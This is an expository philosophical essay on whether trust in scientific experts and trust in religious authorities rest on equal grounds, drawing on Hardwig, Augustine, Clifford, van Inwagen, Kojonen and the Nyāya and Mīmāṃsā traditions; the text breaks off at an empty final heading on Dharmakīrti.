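# Trust in Academic Experts and Trust in Religious Authorities: Whether They Rest on Equal Grounds

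## Believing what one cannot check

People rely on both academic experts and religious authorities for some of their beliefs. Most people who believe that the universe is expanding have never measured the light of a distant galaxy, just as people who believe that Jesus rose from the dead did not see it happen. Both groups took the belief from a parent, a teacher, a book or an institution, and would struggle to defend it from scratch. A common view is that the two kinds of trust still differ, because science rests on evidence and religion on faith. A common reply is that nearly everyone takes science on faith too. Philosophers and theologians have argued over that reply since late antiquity, and it matters to anyone deciding how far to follow a doctor, a climate panel, a jurist or a bishop.

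Testimony covers any case of believing something because someone said or wrote it, so a railway timetable counts as much as a sworn statement. Deference means adopting someone else's judgement instead of working the question out oneself. An expert knows much more than most people about a subject and can answer new questions in it. A layperson is anyone outside the field, so a chemist is a layperson in law. An epistemic authority ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge") is a person or body whose beliefs one has reason to adopt because that person or body is more likely to be right than oneself. People disagree about whether a church can be one.

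"Faith" can mean belief on a religious authority's word, as when a Catholic accepts an official Church teaching. It can also mean a commitment that a person keeps without seeking further evidence, which is roughly how the philosopher Lara Buchak understands it. The equal-footing claim is that trust in religious authority has the same justification as trust in academic experts.

### A physics paper with 99 authors

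The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Most people hold beliefs like these, but Hardwig argues that scientists do so even within their own fields.

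Hardwig's main example is a 1983 paper on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter that physicists produced by sending high-energy light into a chamber of hydrogen at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. William Bugg, one of its 99 authors, described the work to Hardwig. The equipment and the improvements to the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent about 50 more person-years collecting the data. The team split into five regional groups, looked through 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 events that seemed interesting, and found 47 in which a charmed particle had appeared. One group of 40 people, which handled about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on its share.

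According to Bugg, many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. A physicist with the talent and lifespan to do all of this alone would have gained nothing by it, since Bugg expected another team to have a better technique within three years.

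Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, though less so in particle physics than elsewhere. Of 42 articles on particles and fields in the same journal over three months of 1983, only five had a single author. Collaborations have since grown far larger. According to Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated*, the six people who actually wrote the paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves never met in person. Scientists also depend on others when they work alone or in small groups. Hardwig observes that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something looks wrong with it. Fraud therefore horrifies researchers, because it makes them face how much of their own work rests on things they never verified.

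Hardwig thinks that belief of this kind is rational, and his account is precise enough to test on other authorities. Take a layperson B, an expert A and a proposition p. B has not done the research that supports p, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and may not even understand it. B can still have good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p, because B has evidence that A has carried out the right sort of inquiry. This is not evidence for p itself, since hearing of A's work does not strengthen the case for p. Hardwig grants that other philosophers may dispute this use of the word "evidence", but his argument needs only that B's reasons depend on A's. If such belief were irrational, he points out, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each would hold a smaller share of what supports their beliefs. He leaves two options on whether B *knows*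 that p: either a person can know something at second hand, without the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does.

Hardwig insists that a chain of people vouching for one another, however long, must end with somebody who has the evidence, and he limits his argument to propositions for which evidence exists. So anyone who wants to extend it to a church or a scripture has to say who is at the end of the chain and what that person's belief was based on. Sometimes there is an obvious candidate, such as a scholar who has read the manuscripts. When a teaching is said to have come from God, the candidate is a prophet or an apostle, and believers and unbelievers disagree about whether what he had was evidence.

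Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." But he thinks a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, he says, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some nonrational basis. Asking one expert about another, as a patient asks a family doctor to recommend a cardiologist, adds another expert to depend on. *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?* (2024) starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's remark that laypeople "mostly judge what to believe by judging whom to believe." This is about as true of churchgoers as of newspaper readers.

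### Whether trust needs a reason first

Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether one needs reasons to trust a person before believing what they say. Reductionists hold that accepting someone's word is reasonable only if one already has positive grounds for thinking the person reliable. The grounds might be a good track record on claims that could be checked or, as the Victorian mathematician William Clifford required, signs of honesty, knowledge and sound judgement. Non-reductionists hold that it is reasonable to take people at their word unless something counts against them. They argue that the reductionist demand is circular, since nearly everything one could use to check a source came from somebody else's word. Kojonen (2024), in *Trusting in Science and Religion*, applies the point to researchers, arguing that no scientist has seen enough at first hand to establish that scientists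 in general are reliable.

In *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?*, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2023) argues that neither default trust nor vetting every claim is a good approach to science. Default trust gives too much credence to a stranger who makes a startling claim about child development and gives no sign of being a psychologist. It is also too easily lost, because disagreement is normally a reason to suspend judgement, but public disagreement about vaccines is a poor reason to doubt the researchers. Vetting every claim is more than laypeople can do. Gerken proposes "appreciative deference", in which a person accepts a claim because they recognise its source as credible on the matter, as when a patient accepts that a certain antibiotic will clear an infection. This recognition may be detailed, or it may be only a general idea that science is credible.

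If trust is reasonable by default, a child who learns the catechism starts out as reasonable as a child who learns school physics, and the dispute is about what either of them later discovers. If trust needs grounds first, the religious believer has to find some, and it is hard to see what would count as a track record for claims about an afterlife.

### Augustine's argument from parents

The oldest well-known argument that the two kinds of trust rest on equal grounds is in Augustine of Hippo's *On the Profit of Believing*, written in the early 390s (English translation at New Advent). Augustine addressed it to his friend Honoratus, with whom he had once followed the Manichaeans, a religious movement that mocked the Catholic Church for ordering people to believe and promised to lead them by reason alone.

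Augustine asks how anyone could honour his parents if people believed only what they could fully grasp. A son cannot work out by reason who his father is, so he relies on his mother's word. To identify his mother, he usually relies on midwives, nurses and servants, since someone could have swapped her baby for another without her noticing. Yet nobody blames a man for looking after the people he takes to be his parents, and everybody would condemn one who withheld his love until he had proof. Augustine concludes that nothing in human society would remain safe under such a rule.

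Augustine adds a distinction that keeps his argument from excusing gullibility. He writes that we owe what we understand to reason and what we believe to authority, and that the error lies in opinion, by which he means thinking that one knows what one does not know. He believes that Cicero had conspirators put to death, but he is also certain that he can never know it, and he sees no fault in believing it. He also argues that believing something now and then does not make a person credulous, just as one suspicion does not make a person suspicious by character.

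The argument succeeds against the rule that one should never believe on authority. It does much less to show that a particular authority deserves belief, and the midwife is a favourable example, since she was in the room, births are common, and midwives seldom have cause to lie about them. Augustine saw part of the difficulty. He says that a foolish man who wants to follow a wise one cannot pick him out, because one can recognise gold without owning any but must already have wisdom to see it. His answer is that God has to help, and does so through miracles and the great number of believers. Augustine himself came to believe in Christ on a report strengthened by "numbers, agreement, antiquity."

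He does not treat the number of believers as proof. He calls it a great question whether the most widespread religion holds the truth, and takes its size as a reason to look there first. But even as a rule for where to begin, this leads to different religions at different times. A Roman who applied it in the year 100 would not have started with Christianity.

### Midgley's version and Kojonen's assessment

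The English philosopher Mary Midgley gave the argument a modern form to oppose scientism, the belief that only scientific ways of knowing are reliable, rather than to defend any church. According to Kojonen, she argued in *Science as Salvation* (1992) that before accepting any scientific result, one must already believe that there is an external world, that logic is valid, and that one's senses, memory and informants are largely reliable. Anyone who accepts science has therefore already accepted testimony. Her reason for trusting people does not itself come from science. Like the American philosopher William James, she reasoned that refusing to trust also carries risks, and that those who trust can learn many truths they would otherwise miss.

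An earlier article offers a way of telling good trust from bad, which the book's argument lacks. Midgley (1987), in *Evolution as a Religion*, called faith a necessary part of science. By faith she meant any trust that goes beyond proof. The railway engineers George and Robert Stephenson needed such faith in their locomotives, and their backers needed it in the Stephensons. But the Stephensons tested their work at every step, and the backers could follow some of the reasons and form their own impression of the men. Midgley contrasted this "open-eyed" faith with the blind faith that the molecular biologist William Day asked of his readers when he predicted, on very weak argument, that humanity would manufacture its own successor, "Omega man". Since Day was a scientist, the line between open-eyed and blind faith cannot be the line between science and everything else. In *The Idea of Salvation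 Through Science*, Midgley stated explicitly that she was not trying to discredit science itself.

Erkki Kojonen, a theologian at the University of Helsinki who writes as a Christian, accepts the parallel and draws a modest conclusion from it. People who rely on others for their scientific beliefs should not refuse on principle to rely on others in religion, so the word of a religious authority can be a reason for belief unless something defeats it. He then considers two arguments meant to defeat it.

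Petteri Nieminen and colleagues note that doctors rank patients' stories far below controlled trials. By that standard, they argue, the resurrection of Jesus and the revelations to Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, are hearsay. Kojonen replies that trials also depend on reports by patients and doctors, and that readers know of a trial only because someone told them. He adds that we believe people about their own thoughts, which nobody else can inspect, and that he can trust that his wife is not a secret agent without hiring a detective. These replies refute any blanket rule against testimony, but not the narrower point that other researchers can in principle repeat a scientist's work and catch the mistakes. Kojonen answers that Christians have also graded testimony, by the number and character of the witnesses. But the reader of an ancient text does not know its author the way a husband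 knows his wife after years together.

Scientific beliefs converge across cultures and religious ones do not, which suggests to the philosopher Taylor Davis that religious beliefs survive for reasons other than truth, for instance because belief in watchful gods makes people behave better. Kojonen objects that knowledge can be local for good reasons. More people in London than elsewhere know where Westminster Abbey stands, and a revelation that God gave in one place would likewise spread by contact. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doubter can travel to London and no other city claims to have the Abbey. Kojonen also grants that religions differ among themselves far more than the natural sciences do.

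He also concedes that the parallel with science does not by itself support trust in any particular religion. This is a large concession, because a Muslim, a Mormon and a Catholic could each make the same argument, and they cannot all be right where their doctrines conflict.

### Three strengths of the claim

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between versions of the equal-footing claim that differ in strength:

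1. The weak version: trust in experts and trust in religious authorities both rest on testimony.
2. The middle version: both can be reasonable, and for the same kind of reason.
3. The strong version: both deserve the same confidence.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak version, and Hardwig's physicists are enough to establish it. It does not imply the middle version, because gossip rests on testimony too. Nor does the middle version imply the strong one. A weather service and an observant farmer may both be worth hearing for the same kind of reason, a record of being right, yet one may be right much more often. The main disputes, from Clifford's Victorian essay to the recent fights over climate science and vaccine advice, concern the middle and strong versions. They depend on questions that reliance on testimony does not settle, such as whether anyone can check the claim, how the authority gained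 its position and what happens when it is wrong.

"Science" and "religion" are also too broad to compare usefully. Midgley remarked that there is no single occupation called science, and that "religion" is a very elastic word. Physicists can often repeat a measurement under controlled conditions. Sociologists usually cannot, because the people they study change, and they disagree with one another more than physicists do. A church may teach both that Pontius Pilate governed Judaea and that God is three persons in one substance. Historians can examine the teaching about Pilate with the methods they use on any other Roman official, but those methods cannot test the teaching about God. The best-tested physics is far better supported than the doctrine of the Trinity, but the church's claim about Pilate may be better supported than a contested finding in sociology. For this reason, Kojonen recommends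 comparing particular practices in science and religion rather than the two as wholes.

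## Clifford's chemist and prophet

In 1877 William Clifford, a mathematician at University College London, published a comparison of this narrower kind, asking when a listener may believe a chemist or a prophet. He had first read the paper in 1876 to the Metaphysical Society, a club where Victorian believers and unbelievers debated how much of religious belief survived Darwin and the new criticism of the Bible. He was the youngest person ever elected to the Society. In his encyclopedia entry *Clifford, William Kingdon*, the philosopher Luis Oliveira calls the paper's rules about testimony a thinly veiled critique of religious belief.

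In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford famously wrote that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." He argues for this in the first of the essay's three parts, with the story of a shipowner who talks himself into trusting a worn-out ship and collects the insurance when it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford allows a good deal of reliance on other people, though the sentence taken alone seems to rule out most of it, and he even says that a man too busy to study a question should have no time to believe. The second part, "The Weight of Authority", explains when another person's word is sufficient evidence.

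A witness who says something false is either lying or mistaken, and a mistaken witness either lacked the facts or judged them badly. Clifford therefore says that a listener needs reasonable grounds for believing that the witness is trying to tell the truth, has had the opportunity to know it, and has used that opportunity properly. He complains that most people, once they are sure that a man is honest, forget to ask whether he could be wrong.

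### The Prophet and the Buddha

The first witness Clifford considers is Muhammad. He imagines a Muslim arguing that such a good man would not have lied about the most solemn matters. Clifford grants Muhammad's good character for the sake of argument but replies that it is evidence only of his honesty. He then asks how, if he himself fasted alone in a desert and an angel seemed to visit him, he could tell the angel from a hallucination, since doctors know that hunger and solitude can cause delusions. Even if the visitor told him something that turned out to be true, he might have learned it earlier without noticing. And even if the visitor were real and proved accurate for years, Clifford would trust it only on matters that people can check, because its record on those would not show that it had any way of knowing the rest. Some philosophers in classical India had argued the opposite, that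 the success of a medical text supports the reliability of scripture.

The imagined Muslim next appeals to the peace believers have found in Islam and the prosperity of nations under it. Clifford answers that the peace shows that the doctrine is comforting and the prosperity shows that Muhammad understood people and how to govern them, but that neither is evidence about heaven.

The Buddha, Clifford's second witness, has as good a claim to be believed as Muhammad, on the same grounds of character, comfort and reported miracles. But Muhammad taught that there is one God and that people live forever in joy or misery, while the Buddha, on Clifford's account, taught that there is no God and that the good are eventually annihilated. They cannot both have been infallible, so at least one sincere and admirable man thought he knew something he did not. Clifford asks how anyone could be confident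 that the other was not deluded too.

Clifford summarises Buddhism poorly, since early Buddhist texts reject the idea that an enlightened person is annihilated at death. But Buddhists generally deny that there is a creator God, so the conflict remains. How much the conflict proves depends on whether the listener has better evidence for one teacher than for the other. If he has equally good evidence for two teachers who contradict each other, he cannot reasonably be more than 50 per cent confident in either, and with ten such teachers the limit is 10 per cent. A believer therefore needs evidence that favours his own prophet. Good character, comfort and social success do not provide it, because the rivals have them as well.

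He can also try to show that the conflict is smaller than it seems. Kojonen notes that the major religions all have explanations of religious diversity, which often allow that other religions are right about some things. Islam, for example, honours Moses and Jesus as prophets. This helps with the teachings that religions share, but not with those they disagree on, which in Clifford's example include whether there is a God to send prophets.

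### The chemist, the explorer and the whaler

Clifford, who was no chemist, says he would believe a chemist who told him that certain substances, mixed in certain proportions by a known process, produce another substance. A chemist's training encourages truthfulness and a dislike of hasty conclusions. Clifford understands enough of the methods to see how the claim could be checked, and though he may never check it himself, he has reason to think that this chemist did. Other chemists also watch and test the result, knowing that correcting an accepted error is among the best things they can do for their science. Clifford holds that the chemist's authority is valid because there are people who question it.

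The same chemist then tells him that an atom of oxygen has kept the same weight and rate of vibration throughout all time. Clifford refuses to believe it, applying the same limit he set for the Prophet. The chemist may be honest, but he could not know such a thing "without ceasing to be man". Experiments are approximate and cover a limited range of times and places, so they cannot show that something is exactly true always and everywhere. A chemist who thinks they can has judged badly.

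His last two witnesses come from the Arctic. An explorer reports how cold it was and how deep the sea was at a place he reached. His companions can confirm it, another expedition could go there, and Clifford believes him. An old whaler says that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole. Somebody might be able to find that out, but the whaler had no means of doing so, and Clifford does not believe him. (Most Arctic sea ice is in fact a few metres thick.)

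Clifford applies the same rule to crowds and traditions. He imagines an African medicine man who tells his tribe to kill their cattle to appease a powerful medicine in his tent. They obey, nobody can check whether it worked, and their descendants believe the claim because everyone always has. Clifford says that however many people repeat the claim, they add nothing to the first man's word. He values traditions that teach people how to check things. A student of electricity learns Ohm's law, which relates the current in a wire to the strength of the battery and the length of the wire, by measuring currents. If everyone forgot the law but remembered the question and the method, he says, someone could rediscover it in an hour. Nobody could rediscover a forgotten revelation this way, and most believers would agree, since they hold that God chose when to give it.

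Clifford's test thus comes down to two questions about any claim. Could a human being find this out? And has this informant done so?

Clifford's question about the informant is too strict for modern research. He wants the informant to have done the checking personally, and he declares anyone who only passes a claim along "out of court". That would disqualify every chemistry teacher who has not repeated the experiments in the textbook. It would also disqualify Bugg, the physicist in Hardwig's example, since no single author had checked the whole charmed-particle paper. A sensible revision is to ask whether the people who first made the claim together did the checking, and whether the informant is well placed to know that they did. A church can make the same revision, and the question then is whether the prophet or apostle did the checking.

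An informant can pass Clifford's test on one subject and fail it on another. In *The Rationality of Belonging*, Cabral (2026) describes an imaginary Christian, Abelia, who believes on her church's word that God created the universe in seven days and on scientists' word that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Cabral argues that each belief, taken separately, follows the reasonable rule that non-experts in a field should defer to its experts. Abelia's minister is honest and knows scripture and doctrine well, so by Clifford's test he is a good witness to what Genesis says and how his church reads it. Like the whaler, though, he is not in a position to know the age of the universe, unless Genesis came from someone who was.

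### Claims about the distant past

A test based on what human beings can find out might seem to exclude much of modern physics, which describes events billions of years before humans existed. Clifford's oxygen example is a convenient case to check, because astronomers have since investigated both parts of the chemist's claim.

Oxygen forms in stars, and the universe began without any. According to the European Southern Observatory's announcement *Oxygen discovered in most distant known galaxy* (2025), two teams separately detected oxygen in a galaxy whose light left it when the universe was less than 300 million years old. So Clifford was right not to take the chemist's word that oxygen has existed throughout all time.

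The claim about vibration has held up much better. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Constraints on the variation of the fine-structure constant*, used a pair of lines that oxygen gives off, with wavelengths of 4,960.295 and 5,008.240 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). The gap between the lines, divided by their average wavelength, depends on the square of the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. The expansion of the universe stretches both lines by the same factor and so leaves this ratio alone. If R is the ratio, the fractional change in the constant since the light set out is approximately

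½ × (R then ÷ R now − 1).

The team measured it in 621 spectra from 578 galaxies. They found no change larger than one or two parts in 10,000 over the past 13.2 billion years. The method would miss a change that altered both wavelengths in the same proportion, because that would look the same as the expansion of the universe.

Other astronomers have set a tighter limit on change over a shorter period. In *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations of the fine structure*, Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025) compared the light that water and methylidyne molecules absorb in a distant galaxy. A change in the fine-structure constant would shift the lines of methylidyne relative to those of water. The team found that the constant was within 0.55 parts per million of its present value when the universe was about half its present age.

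Earlier results had disagreed. From 1999 onwards, a group studying light from quasars, which are very bright and distant galactic centres, reported that the constant had differed by a few parts per million, and later that the difference depended on the direction in the sky. Other measurements with better instruments found no change, and Muller and colleagues think errors in the earlier measurements most likely explain the signal. Michael Murphy, who co-wrote several of the papers that reported a change, also co-wrote the paper that set the new limit. Clifford thought this kind of watching and testing gave the chemist his authority.

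Clifford does not require people to witness an event or make it happen again in order to "find out" about it, a standard that nearly all of history would fail. In the third part of the essay he allows people to believe things beyond their experience if they infer them by assuming that what they do not know is like what they do know. He accepts on this basis that the siege of Syracuse took place in the fifth century BC, because manuscripts describe it and people seldom forge histories without a motive. Physicists' claims about the past can pass his test in the same way if their limits are stated. "Unchanged to within two parts in 10,000 for 13.2 billion years" is an approximate statement about a limited period, which is what Clifford thought experiments could deliver. Nobody has shown that the constant is exactly the same always and everywhere.

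This reading creates a difficulty for Clifford. If people may infer what nobody can witness, the test does not rule out in advance a theologian's argument from the order of the world to the existence of God. But anyone can examine that argument without taking a prophet's word for anything, so it does not support the prophet's authority.

### Private experience and hearsay

If Clifford's test required that the listener could check a claim, it would rule out most of what people say about themselves, since nobody can feel another person's headache. It does not rule out these reports if it requires only that some human being could find the thing out, because the person with the headache can. Clifford himself accepts this sort of observation, writing that a man who looks inward and finds a wish to do good to others has verified it directly. Listeners also have ordinary reasons to believe reports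 of pain, because they have had pains of their own and can see how people in pain behave.

A prophet passes in the same way for part of what he says, since he is the one who had the vision. A patient knows best whether his chest hurts but is a poor judge of whether his heart is the cause. Likewise, Muhammad was the best witness to having seen a figure and heard words, but his claim that the figure was the angel Gabriel is about the cause of that experience. Kojonen writes that ordinary testimony can plausibly establish that someone seems to have had a religious experience that changed their life, and Clifford would have had no reason to object to that.

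Critics of religious testimony often ask for more than Clifford did. Nieminen, Ryökäs and colleagues (2020), in *Nature of Evidence in Religion and Natural Science*, contrast the experiential evidence behind religious claims with the experimental evidence behind scientific ones, and on that basis call reports of the resurrection hearsay. Kojonen also replies that medicine ranks evidence as it does for reasons specific to medicine. One lifelong smoker gets lung cancer and another does not, so no individual's story can reveal the cause, and researchers need many cases. Many other facts are simple enough for one witness to report. He adds that nobody can go back and check the past directly, though he admits that a clever liar can exploit claims that are hard to check. Nieminen and colleagues also accuse religious thinkers of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already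 believes, which Kojonen disputes in *Bias in the Science and Religion Dialogue* (2021).

Kojonen is right that "hearsay" is too blunt a word, because it covers different kinds of claims. Witnesses could see whether a man who had died was later walking and talking, so the dispute about the resurrection is over whether the Gospel writers, working decades later, got the story from witnesses who were not mistaken. Kojonen's replies are good reasons to consider those reports, but they don't support the doctrine of atonement, because no bystander could have seen that the man's death atoned for human sins.

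Clifford himself would have dismissed even the reports. In the third part he says that no evidence could give anyone the right to believe in an event outside the uniformity of nature unless they experienced it themselves. This rule is much stricter than the two questions, and he does not need it to distinguish the chemist from the Prophet. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark, a few lines later, that nobody has the right to believe that nature is absolutely uniform.

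### Whether the rule singles out religion

In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, a paper he read in 1993, the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen objects that people use Clifford's famous sentence against religion and almost never against anything else. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom he considered a formidably able philosopher, knew every argument he could give for this and still disagreed. Learned and honest people also disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder. If the evidence adequately supported one side, it ought to have persuaded the other, so by Clifford's standard nearly everyone should give up most of their contested beliefs about politics and philosophy, which hardly anyone does. Van Inwagen observes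 that plenty of philosophers think Marx and Freud wrote nonsense, but nobody cites Clifford to accuse either man of believing on too little evidence.

Van Inwagen calls the unspoken assumption behind this the Difference Thesis: either religious beliefs have to meet a stricter standard than others, or they do worse by the same standard. To test it, he asks what counts as evidence. If only public things count, such as documents, instrument readings and published arguments, most political and philosophical beliefs fail along with the religious ones. If private insight that people cannot communicate also counts, some believers may have such insight about God. He suspects that an insight of this sort entitles him to disagree with Lewis. He does not claim to have refuted Clifford's principle or shown that any religious belief is justified.

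This criticism of Clifford is partly unfair. Van Inwagen says that the essay nowhere explicitly discusses religious belief. That is true of the first part, but in the second Clifford argues at length about Islam and Buddhism and applies the same rule to a chemist and a whaler. Elsewhere, though, Clifford does what van Inwagen complains of. He says investigation has shown that giving money freely to beggars keeps them idle and prepares "pauperism and misery for the future", a political opinion that was disputed in 1877 and still is.

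The best answer to van Inwagen is to apply the rule everywhere and accept what follows. Someone who does this will hold contested political and philosophical views less firmly. He can still vote for a policy he thinks will probably work, because Clifford says that it is often a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief. Van Inwagen is probably right that few people would live like this, but he concedes that the principle could still be correct.

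Contested questions also differ in whether new evidence can change the debate. One of van Inwagen's examples is a dispute between the experts Stringer and Wolpoff over whether the Neanderthals were an evolutionary dead end. In 2010 geneticists reported that most people outside Africa have inherited a little Neanderthal DNA. A layperson who suspended judgement in 1993 would have done well to wait. No comparable discovery has changed the dispute between Muslims and Buddhists about God.

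Even if van Inwagen's objection succeeds completely, it gives religious doctrine only the standing of opinions about free will or the death penalty, which is much lower than that of the chemist's claim about a compound. His argument could therefore support the middle version of the equal-footing claim, but not the strong one.

### A prophet with a means of knowing

Believers have a more direct reply to Clifford. In saying that nobody can know what human beings could not verify, he assumes that the Prophet had only ordinary human faculties. If there is a God who can speak to people, a prophet may have a means of knowing that others lack, much as a sighted person has one that a blind person lacks. Clifford asks how the Prophet could rule out a hallucination, but believers can answer that God could make a message unmistakable to its recipient.

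This may be enough for the prophet, but not for his listeners. A man who has heard from God and a man who wrongly thinks he has may be equally honest and certain, so the listeners need some way to tell them apart.

The comparison with sight suggests how one could have grounds for trusting claims one cannot check. Suppose a man blind from birth lives among a few people who say they can see. One tells him that a cart is coming, and it soon arrives. He sorts some cloths by texture, asks two sighted neighbours separately what colour each one is, and their answers match. A week later he shuffles the cloths, asks both again, and gets the same answers. He will never see a colour, but he now has good reason to believe what these people tell him about colours. Clifford was therefore too strict in saying that a source's success on matters one can check is no ground at all for trusting it on others.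 It can be some ground, especially when several sources independently agree about the things one cannot check.

For a prophet, the equivalent of the cart would be a specific prediction, written down beforehand, about something he could not have learned or guessed. The equivalent of the cloths would be two people who had never heard of each other's religion receiving the same detailed teaching about God. Believers do claim that prophecies have been fulfilled, but people then dispute when the prophecies were written down and how many meanings they could have. Matching teachings are harder to find. Muhammad and the Buddha separately gave different accounts of God, which is why the conflict between them is a stronger objection here than anywhere else in Clifford's essay.

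A believer may fairly reply that false prophets no more discredit a true one than quacks discredit good doctors. But people can tell quacks from doctors by what happens to their patients, and they can't check many of a prophet's most important promises this way because those promises concern what happens after death.

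## Scripture vouched for by a medical text in classical India

Well over a thousand years before Clifford, a school of Indian philosophers began an argument for scripture with the fact that patients either recover or don't. The school, called Nyāya, specialised in the study of knowledge and debate. Its founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, dates from around the second century, and tradition credits it to a sage named Gautama. One of its aphorisms, numbered 2.1.68 or 2.1.69 depending on the edition, concerns the Veda, the oldest body of Hindu scripture, which contains hymns and instructions for sacrifices. Gautama claims that people can trust the Veda because its authors were reliable, just as they trust spells and medical texts because theirs were.

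Vātsyāyana explained the steps of the argument in the *Nyaya-Bhasya*, the oldest surviving commentary, written in the fourth or fifth century. He held that people who follow the advice in a medical text get the results it describes, and that spells work against poison, ghosts and thunderbolts. He reasoned that such texts are trustworthy because reliable people composed them. The same seers taught the Veda, so he concluded that listeners can infer it is also trustworthy about things nobody can see, such as the heaven that awaits a person who performs the fire sacrifice.

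Vātsyāyana adds a smaller argument from within the Veda, where one passage recommends a sacrifice to anyone who wants to acquire a village. He says people have seen this come true, and that this supports the passages about invisible rewards.

### The reliable speaker

The Nyāya school defines testimony as the statement of an *āpta*, or reliable speaker. According to Vātsyāyana, an *āpta* knows the matter directly, feels compassion for living beings and wants to describe things as they are. Clifford's conditions for believing the chemist or the prophet included honesty and knowledge but not compassion. Vātsyāyana needs compassion to explain why the seers spoke at all. He imagines them reflecting that ignorant creatures can learn what is good for them only by being taught, and have nobody else to teach them.

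Speakers of any social rank can be reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, Vātsyāyana allowed this even for foreigners, whom Brahmins regarded as barbarians. Bhaṭṭa Jayanta, a Nyāya philosopher of the late ninth century, also dropped the demand for direct knowledge, the same change Clifford's rule needed, so a person who faithfully passes on what someone else found out can count as reliable.

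Nyāya philosophers held that a hearer can learn from a speaker without first establishing that he is reliable. Picascia (2023), in *Our epistemic dependence on others*, explains that they distinguished knowing something from confirming that one knows it. Jayanta describes a sick person who refuses every prescription until he has independent evidence that it works. Such people would stay ill more often, and a student who doubted every book like this would never finish one. This position is close to the modern non-reductionist view of testimony.

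But Jayanta restricts this leniency to everyday matters, where people soon discover mistakes. Religious claims concern things ordinary people cannot verify, and people disagree about them, so a hearer has grounds for doubt and needs confirmation. The argument from medicine was an early Nyāya attempt to provide that confirmation.

### How good the record was

Some of the Veda's critics said that its checkable claims were false. The *Nyāya-sūtra* reports their objection that couples who perform the sacrifice for obtaining a son often don't get one. In Vidyabhusana (1913), *Nyaya Sutras*, an English translation with notes, the reply is that the fault lies in how people performed the rite, in the priest or in the materials. The fuel may have been wet, the butter stale, the priest unlearned or his fee too small. According to the reply, a son is certain if people avoid these defects.

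A doctor may also blame a failure on a badly prepared drug, and he is sometimes right. But if believers can explain away every failure like this, no outcome counts against the rite. Even a useless rite would often seem to succeed. Slightly more than half of newborns are boys, so about 51 in 100 couples who perform the rite and then have one child will have a son by chance. Among couples who have three children, about 88 in 100 will have at least one son. Useless spells against snakebite would also often seem to work, because many bites inject little or no venom. Showing that a rite or remedy works requires evidence that people who use it do better than they would have without it.

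Medical texts have the strongest case, because some traditional remedies do work. For the rest of the argument, we can fairly grant Vātsyāyana that these texts have a good record in medicine and ask what follows from it.

### Whether both texts have the same author

The success of the medical texts supports the Veda only if something connects the two, and for Vātsyāyana the connection is shared authorship. Elisa Freschi, a scholar of Sanskrit philosophy, describes an objection to this in a passage that circulates online under the Sanskrit title *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः*: an author who is reliable on one subject may be unreliable on another. Nyāya philosophers tended to answer that the author was omniscient. On this view, the success of the medical texts shows that their author had extraordinary knowledge, and someone who could know that much about medicine could know everything else too.

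This argument works only if nobody could have discovered the remedies by ordinary means. Healers can learn which plants help by trying them on patients over many generations, and learning this way gives them no special knowledge of heaven.

Jayanta dropped the claim that the medical texts and the Veda share an author. According to Freschi's (2012) *Nyāya approach to the validity of Sacred Texts*, he held that Caraka and other human beings wrote the medical texts and that God wrote the Veda. He used medicine only as an example of the general rule that a text with a reliable author is reliable. To show that the rule covers the Veda, he appealed to the agreement of exemplary people in accepting it.

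Both changes create a problem. Hayes (2009), in *Can human beings receive knowledge from non-human sources?*, points out that Nyāya philosophers now had to prove that there is a god who is omniscient, benevolent and concerned with human welfare. Buddhist and Jain teachers, whom many people thought exemplary, rejected the Veda, so Jayanta's argument needs a reason for excluding them besides that rejection.

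### Scripture without an author

Philosophers of the Mīmāṃsā school, who specialised in interpreting Vedic ritual, thought it was a mistake to look for a reliable author, because every author can lie or err and sees things from one point of view. They held that the Veda has always existed and has no author, human or divine, so it contains none of the errors that authors introduce. In their view, the ancient sages only heard it and memorised it. The Mīmāṃsā philosophers also treated a belief as true until something overturns it, and they thought nothing could overturn the Veda's teaching on *dharma* (right action and its unseen results) because people have no other source of knowledge about it.

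Mīmāṃsā philosophers, arguing from the religious side, rejected the idea that trust in scripture and trust in experts rest on equal grounds. They thought the Veda was reliable precisely because no expert produced it.

Vātsyāyana answers that words get their meanings from human convention. He argues that if being eternal made words trustworthy, everyday words would be trustworthy too, because his opponents considered them equally eternal. Nobody could then explain how liars say false things. He accepts that the Veda is eternal only in the sense that people have handed it down and acted on it without a break. Buddhists objected that a text with no author would be unintelligible, because nobody would have meant anything in particular by its words.

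Another difficulty is that an authorless text does not originate with anyone who could have known that its contents were true. Some Mīmāṃsā philosophers held that one can learn from a parrot, and this is correct if someone who knew the facts taught the parrot its sentence. Hardwig requires that a chain of testimony, traced back, end with someone who has the evidence, so a chain that begins with an authorless text fails his requirement. The principle that beliefs stand until refuted does not solve this problem, since it would equally protect any other claim that nobody can check.

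### Dharmakīrti's limits on the use of scripture

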